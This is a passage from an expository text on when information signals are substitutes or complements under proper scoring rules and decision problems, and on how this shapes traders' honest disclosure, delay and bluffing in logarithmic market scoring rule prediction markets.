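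This happens only when the prior is strong. With tests of this accuracy, the two tests switch from substitutes to complements under the quadratic score at a prior of about 86%. At a prior of 50%, the first test adds 0.090 to the expected score and the second adds 0.042, so they are substitutes.

The effect is starker for someone who only has to decide whether to keep the part. Suppose she gets one point for the right decision. She would keep the part without testing it, and she still keeps it after one fail because it is still more likely sound than not. The first test alone is therefore worth nothing to her. She discards the part only after two fails, so all the value comes from having both tests. Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the value of information for decisions need not be submodular even when the observations are conditionally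 independent. They give the same reason, that we may need several observations to "convince" ourselves to change our action.

Noise that shifts signals in only one direction can have a similar effect. In an example from Anunrojwong, the event is 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise, and each signal is the event plus an independent error that is 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise. A signal of 0 or 2 reveals the event, but a signal of 1 is ambiguous. The first signal raises the expected quadratic score by 0.0145, and the second raises it by 0.0157.

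Conditional independence still guarantees substitutes when a signal's value is the largest gain it could give a player across many games. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) uses this measure for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with payoffs between −1 and 1. These games include decisions a player makes alone. If, given the true state, a signal A is independent of everything else the two players know, then having A never raises the largest gain a player could get from another signal B. The machine tests do not contradict this result, because it limits only the largest gain across all these games. B's value can still rise in a particular problem, since the best game for B may change once the player has A.

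Gensbittel and colleagues also find that opposing players' signals are complements in one sense. If everything a player might know is independent, given the state, of what her opponent already knew, then a new signal for the opponent never lowers the largest gain she can get from her own signal.

### When independent signals are complements

Chen and Waggoner prove that unconditionally independent signals are strong complements whenever the Bregman divergence D(p, q) is jointly convex. Joint convexity means that if we average two pairs of beliefs, (p₁, q₁) and (p₂, q₂), the divergence between the averages is at most the average of the two divergences. The squared distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence both have this property, so the result covers both standard scores.

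The proof compares someone who knows A with someone who knows only a garbling A′. The value of B is the average divergence between a person's beliefs after and before she sees it. Someone who knows only A′ is unsure which value of A produced it, so her belief before seeing B is a weighted average of the beliefs she would hold if she knew A. Because B is independent of A, seeing B does not change the weights, and her belief afterwards is an average with the same weights. Joint convexity then implies that B moves her beliefs by no more, on average, than it would if she knew A. If the signals were dependent, B would also change the weights, and the argument would fail.

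The first coin adds 0.0625 under the quadratic score, and the second adds 0.125. Anunrojwong at one point describes the theorem as showing that joint convexity makes conditionally independent signals substitutes. The machine tests are a counterexample, because they are complements even though the squared distance is jointly convex.

Some decisions have a divergence that is not jointly convex. Suppose a person can take a bet that pays 0.25 if an event happens and loses 0.75 if it does not, or get nothing by refusing. The bet is worth taking when the event's probability is above 75%, so G(p) is 0 up to 75% and p − 0.75 beyond it. The event is the OR of two fair bits (at least one is 1), and its prior probability is exactly 75%.

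With no signal she expects 0. If she sees one bit, half the time it is a 1, which makes the event certain and gains her 1/4 from the bet, so one bit is worth 1/8. If she sees both bits, in three cases out of four she learns that the event will happen, so she expects 3/16. The second bit adds only 1/16, and Chen and Waggoner conclude that independent signals can fail to be complements. Under the log score, the first bit adds 0.311 and the second adds 0.500, because "at least one 1" is the two-coins event with the labels reversed.

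The cause is the kink in G at 75%. If the event is certain to happen, a person who acts on a belief below 75% refuses the bet and forgoes 0.25, while a person who acts on a belief above 75% takes it and forgoes nothing. The divergence D(1, q) therefore drops suddenly from 0.25 to 0 at q = 75%. It is not convex in q, because its value at 70% is 0.25, while the average of its values at 60% and 80% is 0.125. The prior is exactly at the kink, so any one piece of good news makes the bet worth taking. Chen and Waggoner note that a slightly curved G with no straight segments would give the same result.

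### Gaussian signals

Many economic models use normally distributed (Gaussian) signals. Suppose the unknown quantity E is normal and each signal is E plus independent normal noise, as when several surveyors estimate the gold in a mine. A belief about E is then also normal, and each signal raises its precision (one divided by its variance) by a fixed amount. The signal's value changes the mean but not the precision, so no signal can leave the forecaster less certain than before, whereas a failed test did so for the machine part.

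Anunrojwong first considers forecasters who must state a whole probability density p for E. The scores in question have expected score function

G(p) = ∫ p(e)^α de,

where α is greater than 1. The quadratic score is the case α = 2, and the log score corresponds to the limit as α approaches 1. For a normal density, G is proportional to the precision raised to the power (α − 1)/2. This power is at most 1 when α is at most 3, so each further unit of precision adds no more than the last, and the signals are substitutes. For α of 3 or more they are complements, and at exactly 3 they are both.

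In the thesis's summary of this finding, conditionally independent Gaussian signals are complements under a wide range of standard decision problems. For density forecasts, however, strict complementarity requires α above 3, and neither the log score nor the quadratic score meets this condition.

Anunrojwong also considers forecasters who state only a mean or a median. Under squared error, an honest forecaster states the mean, and the expected loss is the variance, which is one divided by the precision. Under absolute error, the best statement is the median, and the expected loss is proportional to the standard deviation. Gaussian signals are substitutes in both cases. The gains below omit constant factors and assume a prior with a precision of 1 and two signals that each add 1 to the precision.

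| Forecast and score | G at precision x | First signal adds | Second signal adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, log score | ½ log x | 0.500 | 0.292 |
| Density, quadratic score (α = 2) | √x | 0.414 | 0.318 |
| Density, α = 3 | x | 1 | 1 |
| Density, α = 5 | x² | 3 | 5 |
| Mean, squared error | −1/x | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Median, absolute error | −1/√x | 0.293 | 0.130 |

The result for means depends on squared error. Other proper scores for a mean have an expected score function equal to the absolute value of the stated mean raised to a power λ ≥ 1, where λ = 2 is equivalent to squared error. Anunrojwong proves that the signals are substitutes at every noise level if and only if λ ≤ 2. With λ = 4 and noise variance ten times the prior variance, the second signal adds more than twice as much as the first. Such a score heavily rewards extreme estimates, which a forecaster can justify only after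 several noisy signals.

Normal noise is also a favourable case for substitutes. For bell-shaped distributions with thicker tails, Anunrojwong has only numerical simulations, which suggest that the signals remain substitutes under squared error for a reasonable range of parameters.

If E is instead the sum of two independent normal signals and noise, as with the house and its land, each signal removes its own variance from the total. Let all three variances be 1. The variance of E then falls from 3 to 2 to 1. Under the log score, the first signal adds 0.292 bits and the second adds 0.500, so they are complements. Under squared error each adds exactly 1, so they are both complements and substitutes.

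When the two parts of the sum are correlated, the signals are neither conditionally nor unconditionally independent. Anunrojwong argues that they turn from complements into substitutes once the correlation passes a positive threshold, but the calculation omits that each signal then also helps predict the other. Including this, with all three variances still equal to 1, gives a threshold correlation of about 0.31 under the log score.

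## How the decision at stake changes the answer

Temperature and dew point are complements for a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. Chen and Waggoner point out that the same readings may be substitutes when she decides how warmly to dress, because either number gives her a fair idea of how comfortable she will be. The share prices of two technology companies may be substitutes for someone deciding whether to invest in the whole sector, but complements for someone choosing between the two companies.

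The answer can change completely, as the two instruments from the previous section show. Each was right 80% of the time, with independent errors. One reading gives the forecaster a probability of 80% or 20%, and two readings that agree give her 94.1% or 5.9%.

Suppose someone guesses whether an event will happen and gets one point if she is right. One reading makes her right 80% of the time. A second reading adds nothing, because it either agrees with the first or leaves her indifferent between the two guesses. Now suppose she can instead bet on either outcome or abstain. A bet wins 0.2 points if she is right and loses 0.8 if she is wrong, so she gains by betting only if she is more than 80% sure. One reading is therefore worth nothing, but two together are worth 0.096 points on average.

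| Decision | No reading | One reading | Two readings | First adds | Second adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the outcome | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Bet or abstain | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.096 |

Chen and Waggoner therefore define "substitutes" and "complements" for signals relative to a particular decision. We could also apply the words to the signals alone, but then the relation would have to hold for every decision.

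### Requiring the relation in every decision

Börgers and colleagues (2013) take this second approach. Because nobody can check every decision one at a time, they turn the definition into a comparison of two procedures, each starting with a fair coin toss.

- In the first procedure, the decision-maker sees A if the coin lands heads and B if it lands tails.
- In the second, she sees both signals if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails.

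Her expected payoff is ½V(A) + ½V(B) under the first procedure and ½V(A,B) + ½V(none) under the second. The signals are therefore substitutes if the first procedure is at least as good in every decision, and complements if the second always is.

The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that one source of information is at least as good as another in every decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. So we can compare the two procedures by checking whether one's results could be produced by garbling the other's. If A and B are copies of the event, the first procedure always reveals the truth and the second reveals it half the time, so the first is better. If A and B are fair XOR bits, the first procedure reveals nothing and the second reveals the truth half the time, so the second is better.

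For the two instruments, neither procedure is a garbling of the other. The first procedure always leaves the forecaster with a probability of 80% or 20%. The second leaves her at 50% about two-thirds of the time, and at 94.1% or 5.9% otherwise. The first procedure is better for guessing the outcome and the second is better for the bet, so by this definition the instruments are neither substitutes nor complements.

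A few pairs of signals are both complements and substitutes. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and exactly one of two informants knows the outcome, while the other admits that he does not. Each is equally likely to be the one who knows. Consulting one informant then reveals the outcome half the time and nothing otherwise, while consulting both always reveals it. The two together are therefore worth the sum of their separate values in every decision.

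The prior makes no difference here as long as every outcome is possible, although it did affect whether the machine tests in the previous section were substitutes. We can offset any change in the prior by rescaling the payoffs for each outcome, and the definition already covers all possible payoffs.

### Yes-or-no signals about a yes-or-no event

For a yes-or-no event, we only need to check decisions with two actions, where the decision-maker acts only if the event's probability is above some threshold. Each such decision gives a G with a single bend. We can approximate any convex G by adding up such functions, and an inequality that holds for each of them also holds for their sum.

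Börgers and colleagues use this to find explicit conditions when each signal also has only two values. Assume that each signal is informative on its own. Of the four possible single readings, two for each signal, one makes the event most likely and another makes it least likely. The signals are substitutes in every decision if and only if, after either of these extreme readings, the other signal adds no information about the event.

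To see why, suppose a second signal could push the decision-maker's belief beyond anything a single signal could produce. Then, in a decision with a threshold that only two signals can reach, one signal would never make her act but two sometimes would, so the signals would be complements. The bet in the table works this way. Two conditionally independent tests that are never conclusive always fail the condition, because two agreeing results move her belief further than either would alone. Such tests are substitutes under the log score, but not in every decision.

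Exact copies meet the condition, and so does a pair in which one signal is a garbled copy of the other. There is also a less obvious case. Suppose two teachers have marked the same exam. One says only whether the mark is above 80, and the other says only whether it is above 50. A third of students are in each of the three ranges, and the chance of getting into a certain university is 90% in the top range, 50% in the middle and 10% at the bottom. The first teacher's report leads to a belief of 90% or 30%, and the second's leads to 70% or 10%. After "above 80" the second report is redundant, and after "not above 50" the first is. When we write out the four values, most terms cancel:

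V(A) + V(B) − V(A,B) − V(none) = ⅔[G(0.3) + G(0.7)] − (4/3)G(0.5).

This is never negative for a convex G, because 0.5 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.7. The reports are therefore substitutes in every decision, though a second report can still be useful. Under the quadratic score, the first report adds 0.080 and the second 0.027.

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2007, Börgers and colleagues considered pairs of signals in which each reading of one leads to the same belief as the matching reading of the other. Such signals are substitutes only if they are exact copies.

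### Signals that reverse each other's meaning

When all four combinations of readings can occur, the signals are complements in every decision if and only if there are two readings that each raise the probability of the event when seen alone but do not raise it when seen together, or that each lower it alone but do not lower it together. Börgers and colleagues call this "meaning reversal".

Suppose two drugs interact badly, so that 90% of patients recover if they take exactly one, 40% if they take both and 10% if they take neither. If a quarter of patients take only the first drug, a quarter only the second, a quarter both and a quarter neither, the overall recovery rate is 57.5%. Learning that a patient took either drug, without knowing about the other, raises our estimate of her chance of recovery to 65%. Learning that she took both lowers it to 40%. The records of the two drugs are therefore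 complements in every decision.

If patients who took both drugs recovered 70% of the time, there would be no reversal. One record showing that a patient took a drug would raise her chance of recovery from the overall rate of 65% to 80%, and two such records would still raise it to 70%. The records would then not be complements in every decision. Suppose someone can take a bet that breaks even at 65%, winning 0.35 if the patient recovers and losing 0.65 if she does not. The first record adds 0.075 to this person's expected payoff, and the second adds 0.0625.

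A signal that is worthless on its own complements the other signal in every decision, even if it never reverses the other's meaning, but some of these cases are fragile. For example, learning that a forecaster of unknown quality is unreliable weakens her prediction but does not reverse it. If her quality alone carried even a little information about the event, her quality and her prediction would no longer be complements in every decision.

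These conditions also cover some decisions about quantities. Suppose the payoff of each action changes in proportion to an unknown number, as when an investor decides how many shares to buy in a company of unknown value. Then only the number's expected value matters, and Börgers and colleagues show that the same conditions apply with expected values in place of probabilities. The prior matters again in this version because the definition no longer covers every possible payoff.

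### How few signals qualify

Signals are rarely substitutes in every decision. When two yes-or-no signals are, almost any small change in the probabilities creates a decision in which they no longer are. For instance, if the first teacher occasionally misread a mark, the other's report would no longer be redundant after "above 80". Small changes are less likely to stop signals from being complements in every decision. The drug records would remain complements if each recovery rate changed by a few percentage points.

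With more outcomes or more possible readings, similar conditions are still necessary for substitutes, and in many cases for complements, but they are no longer sufficient.

Chen and Waggoner call signals universal substitutes if they are substitutes in every decision. To rule out most candidates, they construct a G that is zero at every belief a single signal can lead to and at every mixture of those beliefs, and positive everywhere else. Under this G, no single signal has any value. If several signals together can lead to a belief where G is positive, they have value jointly, so they are not substitutes in this decision and therefore not universal substitutes.

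The construction proves that every extreme belief must be reachable from at least one of the signals alone. Chen and Waggoner draw a stronger conclusion, that each signal alone must be able to lead to the same extreme beliefs as all the signals together. The exam reports are a counterexample, since only the first teacher's report can lead to 90% and only the second's can lead to 10%. Universal substitutes are thus close to copies, but they need not all reveal the same thing.

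Anunrojwong looks for universal complements among signals that jointly determine the event. If the signals are informative bits and every combination of them can occur, the event must be their XOR or its opposite, so it depends only on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The bits do not have to be fair. For example, if two independent bits are each 1 with probability 40% and the event is their XOR, the event starts at 48%. Learning that one bit is 1 raises it to 60%, but learning that both are 1 lowers it to zero.

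The drug records are universal complements but not an exact XOR, because they do not determine whether the patient recovers. Anunrojwong extends the theorem to uncertain outcomes, but only for signals that remain complements for every possible amount of randomness. The extension therefore does not cover the drug example, which has fixed recovery rates.

### An apparent disagreement about partial knowledge

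Chen and Waggoner also state that XOR bits are universal moderate complements, meaning they remain complements in every decision when someone knows only a deterministic function of one signal. Anunrojwong proves that if the signals determine the event, universal moderate complements exist only when the event never varies. Both statements are correct for XOR bits because the two definitions of "moderate" differ.

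In the 2017 version of their paper, Chen and Waggoner take A and B to be whole signals or groups of signals, and allow only A′ to be partial. A single bit has no smaller informative part, so for two bits the moderate definition is the same as the weak one, and XOR bits satisfy it.

Anunrojwong uses the definition from an earlier version, in which A, B and A′ can each be any function of all the signals together. For example, A can be the answer to "do the two bits differ?" and B the answer to "are both bits 0?". Someone who knows nothing gains from B (0.083 under the quadratic score), because both bits are 0 a quarter of the time, which rules the event out. Someone who knows A already knows whether the event happens, so B adds nothing. A and B are therefore substitutes, so XOR bits fail the definition.

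The 2017 definition suits a market in which each trader holds one bit, because no trader can reveal a fact that depends on both bits until she learns the other. The older definition is relevant to someone who holds all the signals and decides which facts about them to release. Chen and Waggoner's theorem that universal moderate substitutes are trivial seems to hold only under the older definition. The exam reports satisfy the 2017 definition because each has only two values, but they are not trivial.

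### Where G bends

Few signals are substitutes or complements in every decision, so the shape of G usually matters. Chen and Waggoner name two factors, how far the signals move beliefs and where G is most curved. A signal has value only if it moves beliefs across a stretch where G bends. When G bends most sharply near the prior, the first signal provides most of the value, so the signals tend to be substitutes. They tend to be complements when G is nearly flat around the prior and bends further out, because a person then needs several signals to reach the curved part.

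The two decisions in the first table show both cases. For someone guessing the outcome, G bends at 50%, where the forecaster starts. For the bet, it bends at 20% and 80%, the furthest points one reading can reach. An organiser who can choose the payoffs can therefore influence whether some pairs of signals are substitutes, but not all pairs. With fair XOR bits, the first bit does not move beliefs and the second moves them to certainty, so no choice of G can make the bits strict substitutes.

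### When a signal cannot change the action

If there are finitely many actions, G consists of flat pieces joined at the beliefs where the best action changes. Shah and colleagues ask at which priors two given signals, A and B, are substitutes in such a decision. They call the value that A adds alone the substitute force. It equals the average payoff a person would lose if she saw A and still took the action that was best under her prior. They call the value that A adds for someone who also has B, V(A,B) − V(B), the complement force. The signals are substitutes when the substitute force is larger than the complement force.

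If signal A alone never changes the best action, it is worthless by itself, so the substitute force is zero and A cannot lower the value of B. Because the test is symmetric, two signals can be strict substitutes only if each one alone can change the best action.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, as their example with three states shows. The actions have these payoffs:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
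|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Safe action | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Signal A points to state 1 with probability 3/4 if that is the true state and with probability 1/4 otherwise. Signal B does the same for state 2. The two signals are conditionally independent. Shah and colleagues evaluate them at three priors.

| Prior on states 1, 2 and 3 | A alone adds | B alone adds | B adds after A | Relation |
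|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11, 2/11, 8/11 | 0 | 3/44 (0.068) | 15/176 (0.085) | Complements |
| 1/4, 1/6, 7/12 | 11/16 (0.688) | 1/16 (0.063) | 9/64 (0.141) | Complements |
| 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | 5/2 | 5/2 | 3/32 (0.094) | Substitutes |

At the first prior, the safe action remains best whatever A shows, so the signals must be complements. At the second, A can make the person switch from the safe action to action 1, and B can make her switch to action 2. Because the signals affect different choices, having A still more than doubles the value of B.

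At the third prior, she is undecided between actions 1 and 2, and either signal alone settles that choice. If A points to state 1, she takes action 1, and B can at most make her indifferent again. If A points away from state 1, she takes action 2, and B is useful only if it points away from state 2, in which case she switches to the safe action. Seeing A first therefore reduces B's value from 2.5 to less than 0.1.

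The signals can become substitutes before the prior has shifted enough to change the best action. If we start from the second prior and move probability from state 3 to state 1, the signals become substitutes after a shift of about 10 percentage points, but the safe action remains best until the shift reaches 11.7 points, when action 1 overtakes it. Shah and colleagues suggest that signals tend to be substitutes when they bear on the same choice between two actions and complements when they bear on different choices, but have not found a precise rule.

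They also warn about correlated sources. They calculate what B adds after A by assuming that B's accuracy in each state doesn't depend on what A showed, which is true only of conditionally independent signals. Their theorems about this calculation also hold for correlated signals, but the calculation may then give the wrong value for B. For example, if B is an exact copy of A, it adds nothing, but for the forecaster's bet in the first table the calculation counts the copy as new evidence and values it at 0.096. The argument from V(A,B) avoids this problem because V(A,B) is the payoff from the two signals with whatever correlation they actually have.

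The two-signal test is symmetric, so if signals A and B are conditionally independent, A cannot be a substitute for B while B is a complement for A. The paper raises the possibility of such an asymmetry.

### Why the log score is different

Shah and colleagues conclude that signals are substitutes only near beliefs where the best action changes. Under the log score, conditionally independent signals are substitutes at every prior. These results are consistent because a forecaster paid by the log score chooses from a continuous range of reports, so any change in her belief changes her best report. Her G has no flat pieces, so every informative signal has some value on its own and the substitute force is never zero.

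At the first prior in the three-state example, A had no value on its own for choosing an action, but it raised the value of B by a quarter. If the person were instead paid by the log score to forecast the state, the signals would barely be substitutes, because B would add 0.1144 bits alone and 0.1141 bits after A.

We can connect the two cases by limiting which forecasts she may state. If she has to round to the nearest 10%, she has eleven possible reports, and a signal that moves her from 41% to 43% or 39% is worthless because she would report 40% anyway. If she may report whole percentages, the same signal changes her report. As the permitted reports get closer together, fewer signals leave her report unchanged. Under the exact log score, a signal leaves her report unchanged only if it never changes her belief.

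## A market with three trades: when speaking first pays and when waiting pays

An organiser who wants a forecast from several people could pay each of them by a proper scoring rule. She would then pay repeatedly for information that several of them share, and would have to merge their forecasts herself. A betting market would give her a single price, but only if people are willing to bet against each other. Chen and colleagues point out that, by the no-trade theorem, rational, risk-neutral people with a common prior never bet with each other, however different their information, because anyone who offers a bet reveals that she has reason to expect to win it.

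### Paying for the improvement

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, combines the two methods. Under his market scoring rule there is one public forecast, which any trader may change. A trader who moves it from q to r receives the score of r once the outcome e is known, and pays the score of q. Her profit is

S(r, e) − S(q, e).

The organiser subsidises the market, so traders don't have to find someone to bet with. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* presents the rule as a way to help markets with too few traders and to make separate forecasts easier to combine.

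Each trader pays the score that the previous trader receives, so most of the payments cancel. Suppose the forecast starts at 50%, Alice moves it to 80%, and Bob moves it to 94.1%. We use the log score with base 2, so profits are in bits, and a real market would multiply them by some amount of money. If the event happens, Alice earns log(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 and Bob earns log(0.941/0.8) = 0.23. Together they earn 0.91, the same as one trader would have earned by moving the forecast directly from 50% to 94.1%. If the event does not happen, Alice loses 1.32 and Bob loses 1.77, and their total loss is again the same as the single trader's.

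The organiser's cost therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts. Hanson shows that if the organiser uses the log score and starts the market at her own belief, her average cost is at most the entropy of that belief. He also shows that the rule is equivalent to an automated dealer that sells contracts paying $1 if the event happens and raises the price as people buy. Moving the forecast to 80% is then the same as buying until the price reaches 80 cents.

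A trader with belief p who moves the forecast from q to p expects a profit of D(p, q), the divergence that measures how far information moves beliefs. If Alice reports truthfully first, she earns V(A) − V(none) on average. If Bob then reports truthfully, he earns V(A,B) − V(A) on average. Each earns the marginal value of their own signal. Under the log score, this marginal value is the mutual information between the new signal and the event, given what is already public, as Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) also prove in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*.

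A trader's last report is always truthful. Her earlier profits and the score she pays for the current forecast are already fixed, and she has no later trade to prepare for, so she can affect only the score of her new forecast. Under a strictly proper rule, reporting her true belief is the unique best choice. On earlier trades she also has to consider how her report will influence other people's forecasts, because she may be able to correct those forecasts later at a profit.

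### Alice, Bob and Alice again

The smallest market where this matters has two traders and three trades. Alice, who holds signal A, trades first and third. Bob, who holds signal B, trades second. Both know the order of trading and want to maximise their expected profit. Traders are truthful in their last trade, which is Bob's only trade and Alice's second, so only Alice's first trade can be strategic.

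She could report her belief, leave the forecast unchanged, or do something in between, such as exaggerating on some days. Let A′ be the garbling of A that her first report reveals to someone who knows her strategy. A′ equals A if she reveals everything and carries no information if she reveals nothing.

The central argument has four steps.

1. Bob reports his honest belief given A′ and B. As long as different values of B lead him to different reports, Alice can work out his signal.
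2. Alice now knows both signals. On her last trade she moves the forecast to the belief they justify together, so the market ends at the same forecast whatever she did at the start.
3. The payments between the first and last forecasts cancel. If the market opens at the prior, the two traders together expect V(A,B) − V(none), and Alice's first report cannot change this total.
4. Bob moves the forecast from the belief based on A′ to the belief based on A′ and B, so he earns V(A′,B) − V(A′). Alice earns the rest of the total.

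Her expected profit is therefore

V(A,B) − V(none) − [V(A′,B) − V(A′)].

Only the part in square brackets depends on what she reveals first, so she does best by making Bob's signal worth as little as possible. If the signals are strong substitutes, any information about A lowers the value of B, so she should reveal all of A. If they are strong complements, any information about A raises the value of B, so she should reveal nothing. Chen and colleagues used this argument for the log score, and Chen and Waggoner extended it to every strictly proper scoring rule.

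When signals are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements, a trader may do best by disclosing only part of their information at first. Kong and Schoenebeck mention cases in which a trader wants to release part of a single bit immediately and the rest last.

*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) connects Alice's problem to Bayesian persuasion, a model in which a sender decides what to reveal to influence a receiver's action. Alice is an unusual sender because she wants Bob's report to improve the forecast as little as possible.

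### What Bob expects

In step 4, we assumed that Alice leaves the forecast at the belief A′ justifies. Chen and colleagues prove that she always does so in equilibrium, because any other forecast would give Bob extra profit. Suppose Alice is known to report 90% whenever her true belief is 80%. Bob can move the forecast back to 80% without using his own signal, and this correction alone earns him 0.064 bits on average.

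The step also assumed that Bob knows Alice's strategy, although nothing forces her to keep to it. Suppose Bob expects her to use a strategy that leaves him more than the minimum profit, and she secretly switches to one that minimises it. If he knew about the switch, he would earn the minimum. Because he doesn't, he misreads her first report, which cannot improve his forecast, so he earns no more than the minimum. The total is fixed, so Alice gains. Gao, Zhang and Chen use this reasoning in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* to rule out every first move that does not minimise Bob's profit.

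The remaining strategy may not be an equilibrium, because if Bob expects Alice to use it, she might do better by fooling him. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that she can gain at most a negligible amount this way if G is smooth. We can therefore look for an equilibrium in a three-trade market by asking what Alice would reveal if she had to announce her strategy in advance and stick to it.

### Two readings and two coins in the market

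Suppose first that Alice and Bob each hold one of the two noisy instrument readings with independent errors. Whoever reports first earns 0.278 bits and the other earns 0.182, so Alice should report at once.

Now suppose each of them has seen one of the two fair coins and the market forecasts whether both landed heads. Alice earns 0.311 by reporting first and 0.500 by waiting.

| What Alice reveals first | Readings: Alice earns | Readings: Bob earns | Coins: Alice earns | Coins: Bob earns |
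|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her exact signal | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| Her signal, wrong one time in ten | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.406 | 0.405 |
| Nothing | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0.500 | 0.311 |

In the middle row, Alice adds noise to her signal and moves the forecast only as far as the noisy version justifies, for example to 74% instead of 80% for a positive reading. She earns less this way than she would by disclosing fully when she holds a reading, and less than she would by staying silent when she holds a coin.

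Under the log score, Alice gains I(A;B) − I(A;B|E) more by reporting first than by waiting. Kong and Schoenebeck call this difference the interaction information.

The organiser pays the same on average whichever strategy Alice uses, but the strategy affects when the forecast includes both signals. In the market on the readings, it includes both after the second trade, while in the market on the coins it includes only Bob's until Alice makes the last trade. An organiser who needs the full forecast earlier has to change the payments, for instance by discounting later trades.

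The choice of score can also reverse Alice's decision. The two tests of the machine part were substitutes under the log score but complements under the quadratic score. If Alice and Bob each hold one result, Alice therefore earns more by reporting at once under the log score. Under the quadratic score she earns more by waiting, so immediate disclosure cannot be an equilibrium.

The argument can give a clear answer without either kind of independence. In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, Chen, Reeves and colleagues consider a variant of the coin market in which Bob has an even chance of seeing the same coin as Alice and otherwise sees nothing. If Alice reports truthfully first, Bob has nothing to add, so she earns all 0.311 bits. If she waits, Bob earns half of that on average.

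### Choosing who goes first

Chen and colleagues also study a simpler game in which each person trades only once. Alice sees her signal and then decides whether she or Bob trades first. Both trade truthfully, so the order is the only choice.

With conditionally independent signals and the log score, there is an equilibrium in which Alice always chooses to trade first. With independent signals, if the market opens at the prior, there is an equilibrium in which she always has Bob trade first. In each equilibrium, the order she chooses doesn't depend on her signal, so Bob learns nothing from her choice.

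This result is stronger than a comparison of averages because it holds for each signal Alice might have. If she preferred to wait on average but to hurry with certain signals, her choice of when to trade would reveal something about her signal. In the coin market, waiting is better whether she holds heads or tails. With heads, she expects 0.208 bits from going first and 0.5 from going second, and with tails she expects 0.415 and 0.5.

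The condition about the opening forecast matters because the first trader can profit by correcting a wrong one. If the coin market opened at 90%, the first trader would earn about 1.7 bits by correcting it to 25%, far more than anyone could gain by waiting. In the three-trade market, Alice can both profit from the correction and gain by waiting. She corrects the forecast to the prior on her first trade, which reveals nothing about her coin, and saves her own information for the third trade.

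Chen and colleagues use the game about order to show that honesty is an equilibrium in the three-trade market when signals are conditionally independent. Suppose Alice considers moving the forecast to some number r that is not her true belief. We can split an honest first trade into a move to r and a move from r to her belief, because the payments for the two moves add up to the payment for one. Both plans then begin with the move to r. After that move, Alice in effect trades before Bob if she is honest and after him if she deviates. With conditionally independent signals, she prefers to trade before Bob whatever the opening forecast, so she has no reason to deviate.

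### When a lie pays

With conditionally independent signals and the log score, truthful betting is also the only equilibrium, as long as every signal changes its holder's belief and no two signals lead to the same belief. Alice reports her belief, Bob updates it with his signal, and Alice leaves his forecast unchanged. Bob doesn't need to know how Alice's instrument works. If she reports 80%, he can use that as his prior and apply Bayes' rule to his own reading.

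Chen and colleagues prove that truthful betting is not an equilibrium when signals are independent and each person's signal affects the final forecast whatever the other person's signal is. To prove this, they calculate what Alice would gain by lying if Bob trusted her. She loses on the first trade because she moves the forecast in the wrong direction, but Bob then builds on her false report and she profits from correcting him.

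For example, suppose Alice and Bob are forecasting whether a committee will approve a project, and each knows whether they support it. Each has a 50% chance of supporting it, independently of the other. The committee approves the project with probability 90% if both support it, 50% if one does and 10% if neither does. If Alice supports it, her honest forecast is 70%. If she reports 30% instead, Bob concludes that she opposes it. He then moves the forecast to 50% if he supports the project and to 10% if he opposes it. The correct forecasts are 90% and 50% respectively, and Alice corrects the forecast on her last trade.

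| Market | Lost on the first trade by lying | Earned on the last trade | Net gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy readings | 1.200 | 0.809 | −0.391 |
| Committee vote | 0.489 | 0.634 | 0.145 |

If Alice lies about her instrument reading, by contrast, she reports 20% instead of 80% and loses more than she can recover. Given her own reading, Bob's will probably agree with the truth and pull the forecast back towards 50%, which limits how wrong he will be. Chen and colleagues show that for conditionally independent signals the net loss from imitating another signal is never negative, because it equals the divergence between what Alice expects Bob's signal to be and what she would expect if the imitated signal were real.

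With independent signals, Alice's signal tells her nothing about Bob's, so averaging the correct final forecasts over Bob's possible signals gives her honest first report, and averaging Bob's mistaken forecasts gives her false one. The divergence is jointly convex, so the average divergence between the correct and mistaken forecasts is at least the divergence between the two reports. The last trade therefore earns back at least what the first trade lost, and strictly more under the assumption that every signal makes a difference.

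This rules out an honest first move by Alice but leaves open what she does instead. Bob will not keep trusting her if she has a reason to lie. Chen and colleagues did not settle whether the market has an equilibrium, and Gao and colleagues later showed that it does. They assume that different signals always lead to different beliefs, and prove that Alice leaves the forecast at the prior on her first move in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In the committee market, she earns 0.147 bits this way, compared with 0.119 if she reveals her position at once. To prove that the equilibrium exists, they had to specify how Bob would react to every unexpected forecast Alice might make, so that she would not gain by making one.

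The result for conditionally independent signals extends to any finite number of traders and trades. Chen and colleagues start from each trader's last trade and work backwards. They treat everyone who trades between two of Alice's turns as a single Bob who holds all their signals. His combined signal is still conditionally independent of hers, so she again prefers to report at the earlier turn. Every trader therefore reveals their whole signal on their first trade. For independent signals, truthful betting is not an equilibrium in these longer markets either.

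### Bluffing with two coins

Chen and colleagues define bluffing as betting against one's own information to mislead later traders and then profiting from their mistakes. They illustrate it with the two-coin market, which opens at 25% if the coins are fair. When Alice trades honestly, she moves the forecast to 50% if she holds heads and to 0% if she holds tails.

Honesty cannot be an equilibrium here. If Bob trusted Alice completely, she could report 50% when she held tails. If Bob held heads, he would then conclude that both coins had landed heads and move the forecast to 100%. As Chen and colleagues point out in the earlier paper, Alice would then move it to 0% and collect an infinite payout, because the log score puts no limit on the reward for correcting a forecast that was certain and wrong.

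To find an equilibrium with bluffing, they restrict Alice's first move to two options. She can be truthful, or she can act as if she had heads. The options differ only when she holds tails.

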